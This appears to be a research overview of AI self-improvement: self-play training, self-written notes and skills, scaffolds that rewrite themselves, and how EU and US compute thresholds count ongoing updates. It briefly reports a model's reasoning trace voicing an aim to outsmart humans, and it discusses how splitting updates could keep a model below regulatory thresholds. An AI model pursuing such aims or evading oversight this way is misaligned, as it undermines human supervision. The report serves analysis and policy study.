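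Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion parameters improved by 5.7 points, one with 7 billion by 10.2, and one with 14 billion by 13.2. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2, and one of its reasoning traces included a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues take this as a reason for people to keep supervising such loops, even when no one has to write the problems, though one strange passage is not evidence of a plan.

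### Learning to repair real software

The strongest successor is probably Self-play SWE-RL, which researchers at Meta and two universities posted in December 2025 and presented at a major conference in 2026. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model practising alone with Python can learn only what follows from Python's rules and what it already knows. Like a person locked in a room with a Python interpreter, it could master the language but would never learn how people build large programs. The researchers therefore gave their model real software projects.

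The model first breaks a software project, then tries to repair it. When it creates a bug, it must supply tests that pass on the original code and fail on the broken version. Software checks that the tests do this and that every altered file contributes to the bug. A valid bug that some but not all repair attempts fix earns a reward of 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. If a quarter succeed, the reward is 0.55. If all or none succeed, it is −0.8, and an invalid bug earns −1. Failed repairs become new, more complicated bugs for the model to work on.

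Wei and colleagues report gains of 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, two tests that use real software problems. They also trained the same starting model with the same settings on bug reports and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play version stayed ahead throughout training, even though the benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, which self-play had never used. This comparison is better evidence than Absolute Zero's comparison with other teams' models, though the self-play loop still relied on projects that people had written.

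When given a simple instruction to create bugs, the model soon resorted to trivial one-line changes that taught it little. Telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes worked better.

### What happens when bad tasks get through

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) switched off the parts of a loop like Absolute Zero's one at a time. Their 4-billion-parameter model began with about 14% accuracy at predicting program outputs. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy reached 67% to 71%. Without the filter, it fell below 1%, even when the solver's reward came from Python's actual output. The model had filled its training pool with programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn.

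Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, but their own control experiment qualifies this. In a tiny artificial language where every valid program has exactly one output, models trained without a filter held steady when rewarded for correct answers and got worse when rewarded for agreeing with themselves. Checking the answers can therefore be enough if the environment guarantees that every question has an answer.

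When the team let 20% of the invalid programs through the filter, accuracy remained at 65%. At 40%, accuracy dropped to 0.4%, but a broader average across several tests was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

Training a model on data it generates can improve it at first and then gradually make it worse. R-Zero, a 2025 method for mathematics, has no outside checker and treats the model's most common answer as correct. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a model that initially averaged 46.2 on seven mathematics tests. The average peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 by the tenth.

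Much of the trouble came from questions with missing or contradictory conditions. R-Zero keeps questions on which the model's answers partly agree, because these should be moderately difficult. But a badly posed question also splits the answers, so the filter is more likely to keep it. By the fifth round, 39.5% of the generated questions were valid, compared with 27.6% of the questions the filter kept. By the tenth, the most common answer was correct for 2% of the valid questions.

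Li and colleagues' alternative, R-Quest, teaches the model to reject invalid questions and compares new questions with one another to limit repetition. Its best score was 51.9, in the tenth round. But the loop ran without outside help only after the team had used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, to label examples of valid and invalid questions.

### Do the gains level off?

In most of these experiments, the gains level off. R-Quest's best score in its first five rounds was 51.64, and the next five added less than 0.3 points. In Pu and colleagues' filtered loop, the model improved quickly for about 160 training steps, then more slowly until about step 440, when it stopped improving. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks entered the training pool. Letting in more invalid tasks didn't help, and the team suggests adding problems from outside instead. *Self-Play Only Evolves When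 Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) likewise describes STaR and similar methods as levelling off once they have used up what the original model could already produce.

Most of this evidence comes from small models and may understate what larger ones can do. In the Absolute Zero experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving on tasks like those it had practised, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 steps. Self-play has gone much further in games. *SPADE* (2026) recounts that AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go without any human games and reached superhuman play. But the rules of a game identify the winner exactly, and in self-play the opponent improves as the player does. Language models that train themselves can be checked this exactly in only a few fields.

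Software can check code and mathematics more easily than most other work, but even in coding, Wei and colleagues avoided generating written bug reports because software can't easily judge their quality. Experts may need days to agree on whether a legal opinion or treatment plan is correct, or the answer may take months to become clear. A developer can ask a model to grade such work, but Zweiger and colleagues argue that the model's existing ability to judge then limits how far it can improve. Skills do carry over between subjects to some extent. R-Quest trained only on mathematics and gained about 4 points on tests of both coding and general reasoning, although those tests also have definite answers.

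### Laboratory loops and deployed systems

All of these experiments ran in a laboratory, where researchers could stop the loop, test each checkpoint and discard the failures. Developers have already used the simpler form before release, and Zhao and colleagues name OpenAI's o1 as among the first models to apply STaR's basic idea on a large scale. Such training usually relies on problems people have selected. The evidence for models that also invent their own problems comes from much smaller research projects.

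A deployed system that trains on data it generates would start from records of use. Zweiger and colleagues imagined an agent that finishes a task, writes training notes about it and then updates its own weights, but did not build one. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote that methods for changing weights after release were still being researched. Cursor's Composer learns from live use, but its users supply the tasks and much of the reward. There is no public evidence that any widely used general-purpose model improves after release by generating, checking and training on its own data.

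The main difficulty is again finding a reliable checker. A record of a customer-service conversation doesn't include a correct answer to check against, and the customer's satisfaction is a poor substitute, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy. Coding agents have an advantage because they can often run tests on their work. A developer could also collect deployment records, turn them into practice tasks in the laboratory and release only the checkpoints that pass its tests. The result would look like a routine update to customers, even if the model had written most of the data used to train it.

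## How can a system improve while its weights stay fixed?

An AI system can also improve after release without further training if the text or software around its model changes. A model's answer depends on its weights and on what is in its context window, so better notes or tools can improve its work while the weights stay the same. In storage-based learning, the system writes those notes itself and keeps them for later sessions.

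### From one session to the next

Suppose an agent enters invoices for a company. In its first session, the accounting software rejects an invoice because supplier numbers need eight digits and the agent typed six. The agent adds two zeros at the front, and the software accepts the number. Afterwards, the model condenses the session record into a short note, such as "Supplier numbers have eight digits, so add zeros at the front." A week later, a new session starts with an empty context window. The scaffold searches the store for notes about invoices and puts this one in the window, so the agent gets the number right the first time.

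Any of these steps can fail. The model may draw the wrong lesson or leave out a detail that matters later. The scaffold may not find the note, or the model may read it and carry on as before.

Chatbot memory works in much the same way, but mostly stores facts about the user. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish factual knowledge, such as a customer's billing record, from capabilities, which are what a system can do across many tasks. A chatbot that remembers a user is vegetarian will suggest better dinners for her, but it won't be better at planning meals in general.

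Skill files come closer to adding a capability because they store procedures. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable folder of instructions for one class of tasks, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent uses each skill's name and one-line description to decide whether to open it. Because a skill is a set of files, it can work with different models. The paper counts about 2 million skills in the spring of 2026, up from 37,000 in January, though the total may include duplicates.

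A system can also edit its own standing instructions, the text the model receives at the start of every task. Each lesson added there applies to all later work without having to be looked up.

### Agentic Context Engineering

Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested a system of this kind called ACE. It keeps a "playbook", a long list of short entries, each with a count of how often it has helped or misled the model. One model performs three roles:

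- As the generator, it attempts a task with the playbook in its context window and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
- As the reflector, it reads the record of the attempt and works out what went right or wrong.
- As the curator, it turns those lessons into a few new or corrected entries.

Ordinary software then merges the changes into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

ACE edits single entries because rewriting everything at once can destroy the notes. In one run of an earlier method, the model rewrote all its notes after each task. By step 60 they had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no notes. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. A system that relies on its notes can lose what it has learned in a single bad edit, even though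 its weights don't change. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), a follow-up to ACE, lists immunity to catastrophic forgetting among the advantages of changing context instead of weights, but that immunity covers only the weights.

The main test used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, such as email, that an agent operates by writing code. A second test used two sets of financial questions. The model was DeepSeek-V3.1 throughout, and the table compares the model using ACE with the same model using a fixed prompt.

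| How the model acquired its notes | AppWorld average (%) | Finance average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No notes, fixed prompt | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| From practice tasks, with correct answers supplied | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| From practice tasks, without correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |
| During the test itself, without correct answers | 56.1 | 72.9 |

The setup in the last row most closely resembles learning after release. The agent attempted each test task before learning from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. On AppWorld it gained 13.7 points this way, and 17.1 when it began the test with notes from practice.

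The finance average obscures a drop in accuracy on one of its two parts, in which the model labels entries in financial reports with one of 139 types. When the model learned during the test without correct answers, its accuracy on this part fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. In AppWorld, code either runs or fails, so the agent gets some feedback even when nobody supplies the answer. But a wrong label produces no error message, so the reflector can record a mistake as a lesson. Self-generated training data has the same weakness when the checker is unreliable.

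ACE needed only 357 attempts and about two hours and 40 minutes to build the AppWorld playbook from practice. None of that computation counts as training, because the weights never changed.

### Skills written by people and by models

*SkillsBench* is less encouraging about notes that models write for themselves. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to cybersecurity, and software checks the results. Li, Liu and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the part of the scaffold that runs the model and connects it to files and tools. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, the team also had the model write its own skills.

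| Model and harness | Pass rate without skills (%) | Change with people's skills (points) | Change with the model's own skills (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | +24.8 | −11.5 |

The models did worse with their own skills than with none. Li, Liu and colleagues give three reasons. The agent solving the task sometimes never found the skills, writing the skills interfered with solving the task, and some of the advice was wrong but stated confidently. Poor writing therefore explains only part of the loss. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a much smaller average loss of 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, which used other models and a slightly different set of tasks.

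But *SkillsBench* didn't test learning from use. The model wrote its skills before anyone had attempted the task, with instructions not to solve it, and a fresh session then had to work from those skills. ACE's notes came from attempts and their results. The two findings are compatible if a model's notes help only when they record something it has discovered, rather than what it already believed. Researchers have begun to test this more directly. *SkillJuror* (2026) describes a method that writes skills from successful and failed attempts, and a benchmark that evaluates continual skill-learning methods.

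Human-written skills probably help less in ordinary use than in this benchmark, because its organizers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and used only skills in the top quarter of the organizers' own quality scores. Even so, the model did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the skill prescribed an elaborate method where the model's usual approach was better.

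The effect on a single task can be large. On one intrusion-detection task, the average pass rate rose from zero to 81.5% when the agents had the right skill. An evaluator who tested the same models without the skill would have concluded that they couldn't do the task.

It is less clear how much a system should write down. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, work better from long, detailed notes than from short summaries. But in *SkillsBench*, scores rose by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills, 10.1 on tasks with four or more, and only 0.7 with the most comprehensive documents. The right length may depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need only a brief instruction, and the notes in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

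A large store also creates a search problem. Agents in *SkillsBench* usually found the relevant skill, but each task came with its own small collection. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents on harder versions of this choice, including a search through 34,000 skills. Performance dropped substantially once agents had to decide on their own which skills to load and pick out the useful ones. A system that took notes for several years would face the same problem unless it also became good at deleting them.

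### A system that rewrites its own scaffold

A scaffold is software, so a coding agent can edit it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that repeatedly edits its own scaffold. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a coding benchmark instead.

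The experiment began with one simple agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed frozen. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the software picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reviewed the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version then attempted ten benchmark tasks, and more if it did well. The archive kept every version that could still edit code, including weak ones, because a poor version sometimes led to a good one several rounds later.

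The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from fairly ordinary improvements, such as learning to view part of a file by line number, to replace a single passage, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

Two control experiments help explain the gains. In one, the original agent made all the changes to later agents, so the agent doing the editing never improved. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the system always built on its latest version, and a bad change made further progress harder. Both controls finished behind the full system, which suggests that becoming a better programmer helped the agent improve itself.

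The SWE-bench score is probably somewhat inflated, because the search used the same tasks to choose agents and to report their results. Tests on a different benchmark are more convincing. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The one developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the original agent. Some of the improvement was general, but how much depended on which benchmark the agent was developed on.

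The new scaffold also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the new one, while o3-mini rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. A better scaffold can therefore improve the performance of a model it wasn't developed with, but the model still limits the result.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was a laboratory experiment. Its SWE-bench run took about two weeks in an isolated environment, and the agents could not change the procedure that selected them. Live-SWE-agent, a later system, is closer to learning in use. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as changing its own tools while it works on a software problem.

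*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines "systems gain" as the increase in capability from enhancements added after pre-training and standard post-training, such as tools, elaborate prompts, multi-agent scaffolds and self-improvement schemes. Its main example is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw not yet known to the software's makers.

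The term "systems gain" overlaps with continual learning but does not mean the same thing. A person can produce a systems gain by adding a debugger once, and Goemans and colleagues also include fine-tuning for a narrow use, which changes weights. They discuss continual learning separately, as one of the sources of gain that may become prominent in the future, and say it typically requires the weights to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues define continual learning more broadly, covering both ACE-style notes and a system that alters its own architecture. A rule that used either term would need to define it.

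Goemans and colleagues believe that most systems built on leading models don't advance what AI can do. They worry about the exceptions because a scaffold often costs little compared with pre-training, and anyone can copy it once the recipe is known. They also suggest that complex scaffolds may add more as models get better. The comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini fits that idea, but *SkillsBench* gives it less support. On that benchmark, skills raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 7.1 points from 41.1%, and the weaker GLM 5.1's by 25.7 points from 32.7%.

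### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains large when the settings match. At "max", the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, and at "high" it scored 54.8% and 99.9%.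 TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none", well above its best result on the Standard harness. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model needed fewer tokens.

This comparison measures context management and is not evidence of learning over time. Both scores describe the same model at the same moment, and neither harness changed the weights. But the comparison shows how much a developer could change a system's results by replacing the software around a model that people already use.

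OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarized old context. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but the title of OpenAI's report refers to a tripling, so the two figures may not come from exactly the same comparison.

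François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that testers should not use a harness built for the benchmark but can fairly use general settings available to all of a provider's customers. He accepted that this would make scores from different providers harder to compare. His position is reasonable for a test of what customers can get, as long as the score comes with a description of the settings.

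### The saxophone argument

Patel doubts that a system can improve much by writing notes for itself. He asks readers to imagine a student who tries to play the saxophone for the first time, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes and tries in turn. Patel argues that however many students take part, no notes they could write would let the next one play well on the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain. He thinks the same is true of much that AI systems need to learn at work, and that they can't do whole jobs as well as people if they can only leave files for their next session.

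The argument depends on how much of a job people can put into words. An invoice rule fits in a sentence, and most of what ACE and the Darwin Gödel Machine stored was similar, such as how an application behaves or how to edit a file safely. These systems made large gains because their tasks benefited from knowledge that text or code could hold. None of the tests involved a skill like playing an instrument, so they show that notes can improve a system substantially, but they don't refute Patel's claim.

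Most models are also better prepared than the students in Patel's analogy, who have never played. A language model has already trained on a vast amount of text and code, so it is more like an experienced musician who joins a new orchestra and reads the previous player's markings on the score. An agent can also leave working software for its successor, which can run the program without knowing how to write it. But a musician's markings are little use to a beginner, and Patel's argument remains strong for any ability the model lacks at the start. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold supports this point, since it added 40.5 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and only 10 to o3-mini's.

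There is some direct evidence that revising a prompt can compete with updating weights. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues describe GEPA, a method that repeatedly revises a prompt after reviewing what went wrong. They report that it has beaten GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that updates weights, by up to 10–20% in accuracy with as little as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. Written lessons seem to be an efficient way to learn from a little practice, but a comparison based on a limited number of attempts can't establish which method would be ahead after years of practice.

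The ARC-AGI-3 scores partly support Patel. Astra scored more than 35 points lower when it could carry forward only its chosen notes. The adapter recovered nearly all of that loss by preserving the model's own reasoning, without changing the weights. Written notes and weight updates are therefore not the only options, though this result comes from games, which are far shorter than jobs.

A proper test of Patel's claim would have two copies of a model do the same job for several months, with one keeping notes and the other updating its weights. None of these experiments did that. Most *SkillsBench* tasks would take a specialist one to four hours, and Jenny Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their system would have kept improving after its 80 rounds.

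## Which improvements does a training-compute threshold count?

Notes, skills and new scaffolds can raise a system's score by tens of points, but they add nothing to its training compute because they involve no further training. Weight updates do add to it, but whether a law counts them depends on how it defines the total. The European Union, California and New York all use a compute threshold to identify the most capable models. The EU and California both count a developer's own later updates, so many small updates can together push a model over the threshold. The rules are less clear when one company keeps updating another company's model.

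### The EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

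Capabilities are hard to compare, so the Act also uses a number. It presumes that a model belongs in the class when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the July 2026 amendments left this threshold unchanged. Because the amount is "cumulative", separate periods of training add up. A pre-training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later fine-tunes totalling 2 × 10^24 would together put a model over the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25, although neither would alone.

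The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the detailed method of counting. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The amendments of July 2026 did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, apparently by mistake, since the Commission still offered the July 2025 text on its website in August 2026.

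### What goes into the total

The general rule, set out in an annex to the guidelines, is that a provider has to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to changing its weights. Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all count. The annex sets no minimum size, so a provider cannot leave out an update because it was small.

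The computation a model uses to generate its own training data also counts, unless that data is publicly accessible. The provider has to include discarded examples, so if a model writes 100 examples and the provider trains it on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. This covers much of the computation in a self-training loop, in which a checker may reject most of the attempts.

The annex also lists computation that a provider can leave out:

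- tests that only diagnose the model, such as safety evaluations
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it
- the original training of a larger model whose behaviour a smaller one learns to copy, a method called distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning

The compute used to write SEAL's study notes clearly counts, including for the rejected notes. The hundreds of temporary fine-tunes that tested the notes are harder to classify. The software needed them to choose the best notes, and the European Commission counts all 100 examples in the case above for the same reason. But they also served as a reward model, and the software deleted them afterwards. The general rule favours counting them, though a provider could argue for leaving them out.

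Learning from live use raises the larger question of whether to count computation that both serves customers and produces training data. When Cursor's model suggests an edit to a customer, it also produces an example for the next round of training. Generating text takes about a third as many operations as training on it. If a developer trains on one in every ten tokens that its model writes for customers, generating those ten tokens takes about 3.3 times as much computation as training on the one. Counting generation as well as training would therefore make each update count for 4.3 times as much.

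The annex has no example of this kind. The developer needed the customer traffic to obtain its training data, which is a reason to include that traffic. But the developer would have served those customers anyway, so a provider could reasonably call the traffic ordinary use.

### Training after release

Official texts differ on whether training still counts once a model is on sale. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, describes the compute total as covering work to enhance the model "prior to deployment". Under the guidelines, however, a provider below the threshold should monitor its use of compute throughout the model's "entire lifecycle" and notify the Commission if the total reaches 10^25. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after the model goes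 on the market.

The guidelines' reading is stronger. Article 51 contains no cut-off date, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. For a product such as Composer, the two texts may not conflict, because Cursor trains each new checkpoint before deploying it. The Court of Justice could still take a narrower view.

Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then updates it every day with another 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The total reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 40 days. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. A fixed update schedule makes the crossing predictable, so the duty to notify could arise on the day of release or earlier.

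An update of that size is plausible for a busy product. For a common type of large language model, the annex gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 5 billion tokens uses about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and five such cycles a day use 3 × 10^22. Composer's cycles draw on billions of tokens too.

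Nobody can identify very precisely the day a model crosses the threshold. The guidelines accept estimates within a margin of 30%. For a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the gap to the threshold in this example. That is sensible for a large pre-training run, but weeks of small updates can fit within it.

Under the lifecycle rule, all of a provider's later work on a model belongs to that same model, so its own updates raise the compute total but never produce a new model. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the Commission's 2025 draft guidelines would instead have treated a model as new if its own developer changed it using more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the final version applies this test only to other companies. For example,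 a provider might use 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and add 5 × 10^22 a day in updates. If the draft had allowed those updates to be added together, they would have reached one third of the original compute after 400 days. Under the final text, the provider still has the same model after 4,000 days, although its duty to assess systemic risk continues throughout.

For a time, this could give providers a reason to update an old model instead of replacing it. A model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies this grace period to the model's entire lifecycle. Clifford Chance (2025) found the guidance incomplete on whether later modifications could end the grace period. Under the Commission's wording, a provider's own updates should not end it, so a model first released in 2024 could keep improving until August 2027 before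 it had to comply.

### Updates by another company

Under the guidelines, a company such as Cursor, which built Composer on another developer's open model, is a downstream modifier. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of this is whether the training compute used for "the modification" exceeds a third of the original model's. In its published answers on the guidelines, the Commission calls this a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

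Suppose a company starts with a model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spends 2 × 10^23 a week on updating it. One third of the original is 10^25, and

50 × (2 × 10^23) = 10^25

If the updates are summed, the company reaches one third of the original training compute after 50 weeks and exceeds it in the 51st. If each weekly update counts as a separate modification, the company stays far below one third, because each update uses only 0.67% of the original compute.

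The guidelines contain no rule on adding repeated updates together. A company could rely on the singular word "modification" and judge each week's update separately. It might also argue that the original model for each update is the previous week's version, so the amount of compute needed to reach one third keeps growing. But the Commission chose one third because it expects that much additional training to change a model significantly, and dividing the training into weekly portions does not change its effect. Adding the updates together therefore fits the purpose of the test better, though the wording does not require it.

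The fraction is also only an indicator. The Commission could find that a company has changed a model significantly after 20 weeks, or that it hasn't after 60. This lets the Commission deal with an obvious attempt to split up one large modification, but it leaves the company less certain, because nobody can calculate from a training log whether a model's capabilities have changed significantly.

A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a substitute threshold. If the original model has systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP a week, the company in the example would pass it in week 17. If the company could find out that the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its threshold would be higher, and it would pass it 34 weeks later, in week 51.

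If the original model has systemic risk, a modifier counts the wider set of activities in the annex, such as generating data. For other general-purpose models, the modifier counts only computation that directly contributes to weight updates. A company that trains on data it generated could therefore have a much smaller total under the one-third test if the original model does not have systemic risk.

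It can be unclear who has modified a model. When a business adjusts a model through an online service, the business supplies the data, but the provider may hold the weights. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may matter, and the question is decided case by case. If the provider counts as the modifier, the training is part of its own model's lifecycle and the one-third test does not apply.

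When customers train separate adapters, it makes sense to count only the training that went into each version, because the annex refers to computation that changes the weights of "the model". If 1,000 customers each use 10^21 FLOP to train an adapter, they use 10^24 in total, but no single version has received more than 10^21 of that. If the provider later merges the adapters into one model, it has to count the computation used to train all the merged weights. Patel expects laboratories to pool what customers' versions have learned, which would therefore mean adding together the computation used to train them.

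### California and New York

California's SB 53 regulates companies that train frontier models. Its definitions, reproduced by Counsel Stack, describe a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model.

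Under that sentence, a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count whenever they happen. The more natural reading is that all fine-tuning counts, however small, because the law names "any" fine-tuning and then adds "other" material modifications. A developer might still argue that a tiny fine-tune is not a "material" modification.

Consider a developer that trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, releases it and updates it daily with 5 × 10^22. The total after n days is

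6 × 10^25 + n × (5 × 10^22)

The model's total training compute reaches 10^26 operations after 800 days, or about 26 months, and exceeds it with the next update. That update makes it a frontier model in California, even though it involves no new product or large training run. The model was already above the EU's threshold before its first update.

The developer's duties in California could begin sooner. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition. A developer that plans from the outset to keep updating for three years arguably intends to pass 10^26, but one that decides each month whether to continue has no such plan. Most laboratories would also replace the model within 800 days, and if they pre-trained its successor from scratch, the count would restart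 from zero.

SB 53 is less clear about a company that updates someone else's model. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 operations to an open model trained with 9.9 × 10^25. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the result meets the definition of a frontier model. But the company used only about 2% of that computing power, and the definition of a frontier developer refers to the power "the person has used". On that reading, there would be a frontier model without a frontier developer. The alternative is to count the original training toward the company's total, which would make the company responsible after a small change. The first reading fits the wording better, but it is open to dispute.

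The two jurisdictions also differ on self-generated data. The EU's annex expressly includes the computation that produces it. SB 53 refers to computing power used "to train" the model and does not mention data generation. A developer could therefore report a smaller total in California than in the EU for the same self-training loop.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had no provision on later fine-tuning. Amendments adopted in 2026 brought the act closer to California's law, so a developer will probably have to count the compute used for its updates the same way in both states.

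### Compute-equivalent gain

A complete count of training compute can still misjudge how much a system has improved. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a way to express the difference in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). Their measure, compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement:

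compute-equivalent gain = C* / C

C is the computation used to train the model. C* is the computation needed to train an otherwise similar model to perform equally well without the enhancement.

To calculate an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain, researchers need to know how scores rise with training compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds b points on some test, an enhancement worth g points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(g/b). For example, if b is 20 and a set of notes adds 10 points, the gain is 10^0.5, or about 3.2. With the notes, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would do as well on this test as one trained with about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP without them. That amount is above California's threshold, but the model's legal total would still be 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

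Davidson and colleagues reviewed five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and generated training data. Most of the enhancements improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, when required, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates came from published results, not new experiments, and describe the models of 2023, so they shouldn't be used as multipliers for current systems.

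The direction of the finding has held up better than the numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, concludes that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, citing extra computation during use, generated data and self-play. It also notes that frequent updates make it harder to tell a new model from a modified one.

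More recent results are hard to convert into a single multiplier. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on one test by 40.5 points. That gain was worth about a hundredfold increase in compute if a tenfold increase would have added 20 points, but only about a tenfold increase if it would have added 40. Outsiders don't have the data on how Claude models were trained that would show which assumption is closer, and the answer would differ on another test.

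Compute-equivalent gain has no meaningful value for some improvements. The agent that enters invoices learned that its company's supplier numbers have eight digits. If that fact appeared only in the company's own software, no amount of extra pre-training would have taught it to the model. The compute-equivalent gain would have to be infinite, even though the note makes the system only slightly more useful and no more dangerous.

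Weight changes can also be cheap. One of the annex's formulas estimates compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

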